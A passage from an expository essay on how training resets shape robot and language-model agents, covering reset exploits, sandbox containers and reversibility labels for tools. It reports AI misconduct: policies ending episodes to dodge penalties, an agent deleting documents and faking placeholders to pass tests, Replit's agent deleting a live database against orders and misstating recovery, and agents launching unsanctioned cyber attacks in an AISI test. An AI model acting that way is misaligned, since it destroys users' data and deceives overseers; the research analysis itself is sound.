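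The imagined scores did not predict the falls. The three policies earned returns between 3.8 and 5.1 in imagination, while a policy trained in the developers' own released simulator earned 2.1 but fell in only 10% of its physics tests. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall 0.2 seconds ahead in at most 12% of cases.

Most of this failure comes from missing data rather than reset dependence. Every physics test began with the robot on its feet, so the policies failed while they still had their resets. An ordinary walking agent trained with early termination falls thousands of times and learns to avoid falling, but it never experiences what happens after a fall. Singh's policies had almost no experience even of falling, so they had no reason to avoid it. They had also drifted into movements that the simulators predicted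 badly. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' own walking policy.

Resets explain only a small part of the gap. Each recorded episode starts with the robot upright, so the data contain no examples of getting up. But removing the resets would probably not have added any. A good walker rarely falls, so someone has to cause falls on purpose to get them into the data. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 physics episodes. If the recorded robot was equally reliable, it had an 88% chance of completing all ten episodes without a fall, with or without resets between them.

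Singh next tried broader data, generating 6 million steps in the physics simulator. About a quarter came from policies trained earlier in the project, many of which fell often, and a fifth from very noisy or random movements. Policies trained in the simulators learned from this data still did not walk. One of them failed in a new way, learning to end each episode at once, so that its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training. It did this because the reward penalized states in which the learned simulator's predictions were uncertain, and the penalty outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking. The wolf example follows the same logic. This is a true reset exploit, since the episode's end existed only in the training set-up.

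The experiment doesn't rule out that broader data could help. Singh traced part of the trouble to two design mistakes, one of which was that the simulators had trained on only about a tenth or a fifth of the new data. The whole audit also took place in simulation, with a physics model Singh had built by hand.

### States that no policy can leave

A robot may be stuck in a state because it lacks the skill to get out or because there is no way out. Sharma and colleagues call an environment reversible if, from any state, some policy has a chance of reaching any other. If a robot arm can push a block out of its own reach, the environment isn't reversible. As Wan and colleagues point out, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in an irreversible environment, because the agent may enter a bad state before it has learned anything about that state.

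When judging a finished policy, it matters whether the robot could have recovered from its failure. If a walking policy leaves a humanoid on the floor and another policy can get the same robot up, the fall was reversible and the first policy has a gap in its training. But a robot bolted to a table can't pick up a block from the floor however it was trained, so the fair test is how often it lets blocks fall and whether it detects when one has.

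Some states are irreversible only because of how the robot is built. The simulated Ant, for example, needed a wider range of leg movement to right itself. Designers can therefore sometimes remove the need for a reset by changing the robot's body instead of its training.

### Letting the agent choose

Wan and colleagues let agents decide when to reset by adding one number to each action, the probability of a reset at that step. They had to adjust the early, random phase of training, because an agent that picked this number at random would have reset about every second step and never gotten far from the start.

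The table gives the figures for DDPG, one of the four algorithms that did worse on Humanoid this way. They were measured over 10,000 steps with the finished policies. "Automatic" means that the simulator reset the robot when it fell or flipped over.

| Robot | Reward per step, agent chooses | Reward per step, automatic | Resets, agent chooses | Resets, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.15 | 11.47 | 103.5 | 1.8 |
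| Ant | 7.32 | 7.24 | 129.8 | 21.3 |
| Hopper | 4.09 | 4.10 | 104.1 | 54.3 |
| Humanoid | 4.10 | 6.12 | 3,119.7 | 330.9 |
| Walker2D | 4.30 | 4.88 | 1,125.1 | 71.4 |

DDPG used more resets on every robot when it could choose, although on three of them it earned about as much reward as before or more. On Humanoid, where it did worse than a random policy with automatic resets, it reset about once every three steps on average. The number of resets on Humanoid and Walker2D varied greatly between runs, so a few runs may have reset almost constantly and the others rarely.

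Wan and colleagues suggest that Humanoid's much larger state space made the task too hard. Most of the algorithms were still improving slowly when training stopped, so longer training might have helped. As it stands, the experiment suggests that letting an agent control its resets can make it more dependent on them.

### Asking a person for help

On a real robot, a request for a reset usually goes to a person, as in Leave No Trace. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, each request uses up part of a limited budget, and the environment can also force a reset when the agent enters a state the designer knows is irreversible.

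In that scheme, the agent can ask for help only during training, and Sharma and colleagues note that designers need to allow for the loss of this action in deployment. Otherwise, an agent could learn to call for help whenever a mug tips over, and then have no response when that happens in deployment. If people will be available during deployment, it makes more sense to keep the action and score the agent on how often it uses it.

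Someone or something also has to recognise that the robot needs help. Wu and colleagues' rule for resetting stuck scenes read the objects' positions directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to work this out from its cameras, a problem they leave to future work. If the detector misses a fallen object, the robot keeps attempting an impossible task, and false alarms waste the time of the person called to help.

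### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether finished policies really depend on resets, researchers would have to vary how often the simulator resets the robot separately from where it puts it. They could train the same robot with the same algorithm in three ways:

- frequent resets to the usual starting states, with early termination
- equally frequent resets to a wide range of states, including the aftermath of failures, with time to recover
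- rare resets, so that the robot mostly has to deal with whatever it has done

The researchers would train all three policies until they scored equally well in ordinary episodes. This would remove the doubt about the mug experiment, where the policy trained with frequent resets was weaker from the start. They would then stop learning and run each policy for many times the length of a training episode, resetting only if the robot was permanently stuck. They would record the reward per step and how often a person had to intervene. To check whether the robot was permanently stuck, they could start the other two policies from the same state and see if either got out.

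If only the policy trained from the usual starting states broke down, the cause would be the narrow range of those states, and designers could keep their resets as long as they varied them. If the policy trained with rare resets also clearly outlasted the one trained from varied states, it would have learned something from dealing with the results of its own actions that it could not have learned from a designer's choice of starting states. Wu and colleagues compared frequent and rare resets, but they tested only four tasks and did not include a policy trained from varied starting states.

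The experiment would need several tasks, because a result for walking may not hold for moving objects, and far more trials than the hardware studies had. Researchers would need about 460 falls from each robot to distinguish reliably between one that recovers from 93% of its falls and one that recovers from 97%. They could simulate that many falls in an afternoon, but few laboratories would make a 64-kilogram humanoid fall that often.

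## Do software agents carry over habits from sandboxes that are rebuilt after every task?

Resetting a robot takes a person's time, but a program can reset a software agent's surroundings in seconds. Agents built on language models usually train in containers, sealed-off copies of a computer system that can be deleted and rebuilt with one command. An agent can erase every file in its container, and the next attempt will start with them all restored. After training, the same agent may work on a company's only copy of its data, so it matters whether it has learned to rely on the rebuild.

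Several experiments show that language models, like robots and game-playing agents, respond strongly to the rules for ending an episode. There is much less evidence on whether disposable sandboxes make language models careless.

### A new container for every attempt

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) published a full recipe for training agents that type commands into a terminal. They generated 13,565 tasks in areas such as data processing, debugging and system administration. Each task has written instructions, the files the agent needs, a script for building the container, and tests that check the result.

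At each training step, the software takes eight tasks and has the agent attempt each one 32 times. An attempt can use up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent gets no reward along the way. When the attempt ends, the tests produce a score, and the algorithm compares it with the scores of the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = score − average score of the 32 attempts.

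If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the update makes the successful commands more likely. If all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. This happened with about 40% of the sampled tasks. Training still raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard test of terminal work, from 20.5% to 29.6% for a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

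The comparison is fair only if all 32 attempts begin from the same state. The learning algorithm therefore needs resets, whereas most robot-learning algorithms can at least try to learn from one long run. The algorithm also has no estimate of how much reward an unfinished attempt would have earned, which matters when a limit cuts the attempt short.

Most of the training scaffolding has a counterpart in robotics or games, though the match is sometimes loose.

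| Software agent | Robot or game | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| New container | Simulator reset | Rebuilding a container cannot recall a message already sent outside it |
| Cap on tool calls or tokens | Time limit | The agent's own record shows roughly how much it has used |
| Invalid command ends the attempt | Early termination after a fall | The agent could often just try again |
| Agent declares the task done | Wolf running into the rock | Designers want the agent to end the episode, but at the right time |
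| Tests at the end | Reward for reaching a goal | The tests may check only part of what the agent changed |

### Answers cut off at the limit

When a time limit interrupts a robot, the algorithm can bootstrap from its value estimate for the state the robot had reached. If an algorithm has no value estimates, designers have to score a cut-off answer as a failure, leave it out of the update, or penalise its length.

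Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *DAPO*, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Scoring every cut-off answer as wrong penalised sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving those answers out of the update raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, from 30% to 36%. Later in the same series of changes, a gradual length penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. An answer of L tokens lost nothing up to 16,384 tokens, and then received

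(16,384 − L)/4,096

until the hard limit of 20,480, where the penalty reached a full point. An answer of 18,432 tokens, for example, lost half a point. The researchers added their changes one on top of another, so each gain may depend on the changes before it.

Excluding cut-off answers from training treats the length limit as incidental to the task, whereas a length penalty makes brevity part of it. In principle, exclusion also lets an agent that is heading for a wrong answer avoid the penalty for failure by writing until it reaches the limit, much as playfun paused Tetris to avoid losing. A length penalty closes this loophole, but it also discourages long answers to problems that need them.

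In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated the limit as a real deadline. Their agent answers questions by searching and reading the web, with at most ten turns and about 32,000 tokens. If it runs out of either, it scores zero, the same as for a wrong answer. This is consistent for a task that really ends at the limit, because the agent sees the whole record of its attempt and can learn how close it is to running out. But the training only rewards finishing within ten turns, so the agent may benefit little if a user later allows it a hundred.

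How much a software agent can do within a time limit also depends on how fast the computer is. An agent that fails because an installation was slow gets the same score as one that made a mistake. Ivison and colleagues found that one commercial sandbox service often installed programs faster than their own machines, so fewer attempts timed out. Reducing such noise could decide whether a training run collapsed after 300 steps or ran smoothly to 1,000.

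### Declaring a task done

Many software agents decide when to stop, which gives them a direct way to end an episode for reward. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, using a model that draws an image from a written request, inspects the result, and then either edits it, up to three times, or declares it done.

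In their main version, the model lost 0.5 points for declaring an incorrect image done, and a correct declaration earned nothing beyond the score for the image itself. If the image is correct with probability p, declaring it done therefore changes the expected score by

−0.5 × (1 − p).

This is never above zero, so the model has no reason to stop unless it is certain. In tests, it always used all three edits.

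The researchers also trained a version that earned a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and lost 0.5 points for editing one that was already correct. By their calculation, this lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%. The model then stopped editing images it could still have repaired. Of the 116 images that were incorrect at the end, it had declared 112 done. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the main version after the same amount of training.

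This is a reset exploit, similar to the case of the wolf that ran into the rock. Both versions started from the same model and used the same requests and random seed, so the reward is very probably the cause, though there was only one run of each.

The main version has a less obvious weakness, which is that it depends on the three-edit limit to stop editing. Before reinforcement learning, the model made 1.65 edits on average and could stop by itself. After the full training run, it never stopped early, and it spoiled 8.8% of the images that had been correct at the start. In one case, it had drawn the four giraffes the user wanted but counted only three, so it asked for another in every round, and the image ended up with five. Fan and colleagues did not test the model without the limit, but it would probably have kept editing.

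Some commercial agents also stop early. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 minutes to complete all the levels of one puzzle game at one difficulty. Using only mouse and keyboard actions, GPT-5.6-Terra, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna abandoned between 56% and 69% of their episodes, while GPT-6-Astra abandoned none. The agents that stopped may have had a reward that made stopping too attractive, or they may have accurately estimated that their chances were low. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

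### Errors that end an episode

Wan, Wang and colleagues also ended an episode and gave a score of zero whenever their research agent made a formal error, such as misspelling the name of a tool. As with early termination for a walking robot, the agent gets no practice at recovering from its errors.

Once training was over, the researchers tried letting the agent continue after it wrote a badly formatted command. Their software first tried to repair the command automatically. If that failed, it sent the agent a description of the error and gave it another turn. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.711 on 1,176 questions with four attempts each, or about 57 more correct answers in 4,704 attempts.

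Unlike a fallen robot, this agent could apparently continue after an error even though it had no chance to do so during reinforcement learning. This was presumably because the underlying language model could already respond to error messages. Some of the gain may also have come from the automatic repairs, which needed no action from the agent.

The researchers then allowed errors during training too, and saw no meaningful improvement. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether early termination leaves a language-model agent unable to recover, and it suggests that the effect is small for errors such as a misspelled tool name. Those are easy to correct, though, and the test provides little evidence about mistakes that change the agent's environment.

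### Dead ends that nobody announces

Puzzles test recovery better, because a bad move changes what the agent can do next. *LongPuzzleBench* has 114 levels in six games. In one of them, Bolt Unscrew, a player frees wooden boards by moving screws into empty holes. If the holes fill up before another board comes loose, no further move works, but the game gives no signal of this. The agent has to realise that it is stuck and restart the level itself, whereas most game benchmarks restart levels automatically.

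Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 of these dead ends. Without a hint, it recovered in only 8. In two-thirds of the runs, it attributed the rejected moves to execution errors, such as a missed click, and tried other targets. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23 of 24 runs, so it could restart but had usually failed to recognize that it needed to. Also naming the restart button made no further difference.

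A restart rarely led to a better attempt. In 34 of the 45 runs that recovered with a hint, the agent built a new dead end, typically about two minutes later. None of the runs completed the level.

The researchers next tested whether memory would help by restarting failed levels and giving the agent either no memory of the failed attempt, the full record, or a summary it had written itself. Every retry failed, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed the failure on execution or on something it had not observed. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out.

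A human player got stuck in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents, though the human also played hard levels that many agents never reached. The human eventually completed every level. On one hard level, the human filled the holes, restarted with a different opening, and finished on the third attempt. GPT-6-Astra, which could also write code to help itself, repeated the same dead end in its first five attempts and finished on the eighth.

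Training with resets could produce this behaviour. Each training attempt starts fresh, and a failure affects later attempts only through changes to the network's weights, so the agent gets no practice at reading the record of its own failure and choosing a different plan. After training, the weights are fixed, and the agent can adjust to a failure only by reading that record.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that agents judge a move by its visible progress and ignore the options it uses up. An agent with that weakness would get trapped regardless of how it was trained. Their other results fit this explanation better. When they gave GPT-5.6-Sol the rules of each game, the share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In Nut and Bolt, another of the games, no model recovered from a dead end even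 with a hint.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In a puzzle, the restart button repairs everything. Real files and databases may have no such button, and agents have destroyed both.

In a test by Ivison and colleagues, an agent they had trained with reinforcement learning had to extract figures from a set of financial documents. It accidentally deleted the originals, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The attempt scored zero. The researchers found this in a light check of the trained model and did not report a similar check of the original one, so the case can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

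Similar accidents have happened outside tests. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored. In the same month, a user of Google's Gemini command-line agent reported losing files when the agent moved them into a folder it had failed to create. These reports don't show how common such accidents are, because nobody counted how often agents handled live data safely.

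Replit responded to the deletion by separating its development databases from live ones, which gave the agent a disposable database to work on. This is easier to arrange for software than for a robot in a kitchen.

A 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was more serious because the agents acted against outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

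### Whether disposable sandboxes breed carelessness

It is easy to see how training in disposable containers could teach an agent to be careless. Suppose that a destructive shortcut raises its chance of completing a task from p to p′. The tests notice the damage with probability d, and the attempt then scores zero. During training, the shortcut pays when

p′(1 − d) > p.

If p is 0.5 and p′ is 0.6, the shortcut raises the agent's chance of success as long as the tests detect the damage less than one time in six. The damage has no other consequences, because the software deletes the container. If the agent instead kept the same workspace for its next 20 tasks, and the damage lowered its chance of success in each by one percentage point, the shortcut would gain an average of 0.1 successes now and lose 0.2 later. An algorithm that counted all 21 tasks would discourage the shortcut.

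The same inequality shows that an agent can learn to be careful in a disposable container if the tests check for damage. But when Ivison and colleagues had another language model review their original 14,601 tasks, it judged that the tests in 76% of them were too weak to enforce a correct solution. They had most of the faulty tasks repaired before the final training. The repairs raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, from 59.8% to 65.6%, but the researchers did not measure whether the agent also became less destructive.

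Weak testing seems to explain the case of the deleted documents better than an expectation of a reset. The agent recognised that the files were gone for good and did not act as though somebody would restore them. It tried to pass a test that it thought would check only the final state.

The 2026 incident suggests another explanation, that models trained in sandboxes treat other environments as sandboxes too. A model that mistook its target for part of the test might not limit its actions.

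A model might also act out of habit without making any such mistake, just as a person who has practised something thousands of times may do it automatically while knowing that the circumstances have changed. But several other explanations predict much the same behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, the institute itself gave one. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it believed this pushed the models towards more creative and more transgressive approaches. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they thought models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

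An agent under pressure to complete an impossible task might behave this way even if it had never been trained with resets. Christiano and others worry about a broader version of this problem, in which training rewards high scores rather than real help.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same language-model agent with and without resets and compared how it treats things it cannot restore. The closest is the experiment on the research agent that trained with errors allowed, but it changed when episodes ended rather than what a reset restored, and it measured only whether the answers were correct.

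Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give one group of agents a new container for every task and let another group keep the same files and databases for a hundred tasks in a row. Both groups would need the same tests, since otherwise a difference might come from better checking. The researchers could then put each agent in an unfamiliar workspace full of files unrelated to its task and count how many it damages. The main obstacle is that the learning algorithm compares the scores of attempts that start from the same state. If 32 attempts each leave their workspace in a different condition, the next 32 start from different states, and comparing their scores is no longer fair.

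The idea that resets make agents careless is plausible but will remain unproven until somebody runs that experiment. There is better evidence that weak tests and pressure to finish are causes, and both would remain if designers stopped rebuilding containers.

### Labelling actions by whether they can be undone

Designers can reduce the damage even without knowing its cause, by having software check each action before the agent takes it. *Leave No Trace* did this for robots by learning to estimate whether the robot could return to its starting state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead proposes that people label each of an agent's tools with one of five classes.

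| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it | Never act without approval |

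An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has saved the earlier state, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Posting a public message, for example, doesn't qualify once an outsider has read it, even if the agent can delete it. Any tool without a label counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. These labels are still uncertain. When one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, for example about whether an outsider might see a change.

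They also tested their rules on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, somebody had attacked the agent by hiding instructions in material it would read. The researchers could match 29 successful attacks to a specific action. Their rules would have paused the agent before all 29, whereas a simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18. The new rules would have caught the other 11 only because they treat a visit to a web page as a way for information to leak out. Ordinary runs would have needed 1,904 approvals under the new rules and 1,895 under the simpler one, or about 1.6 per run in both cases.

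These are projections from old recordings, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their system has reduced any real harm. They also did not test whether people would read the requests carefully or just approve them all.

The experiments with undoing actions are more convincing because they involved running the commands and checking the results. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's. A method that compared the versions and merged them kept the colleague's paragraph. When both had edited the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

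In a shared workspace, an agent that tries to fix a mistake by restoring everything to its earlier state can do more damage than the mistake did, because it can also erase other people's work. This problem never arises in a training container, where nobody else is working.
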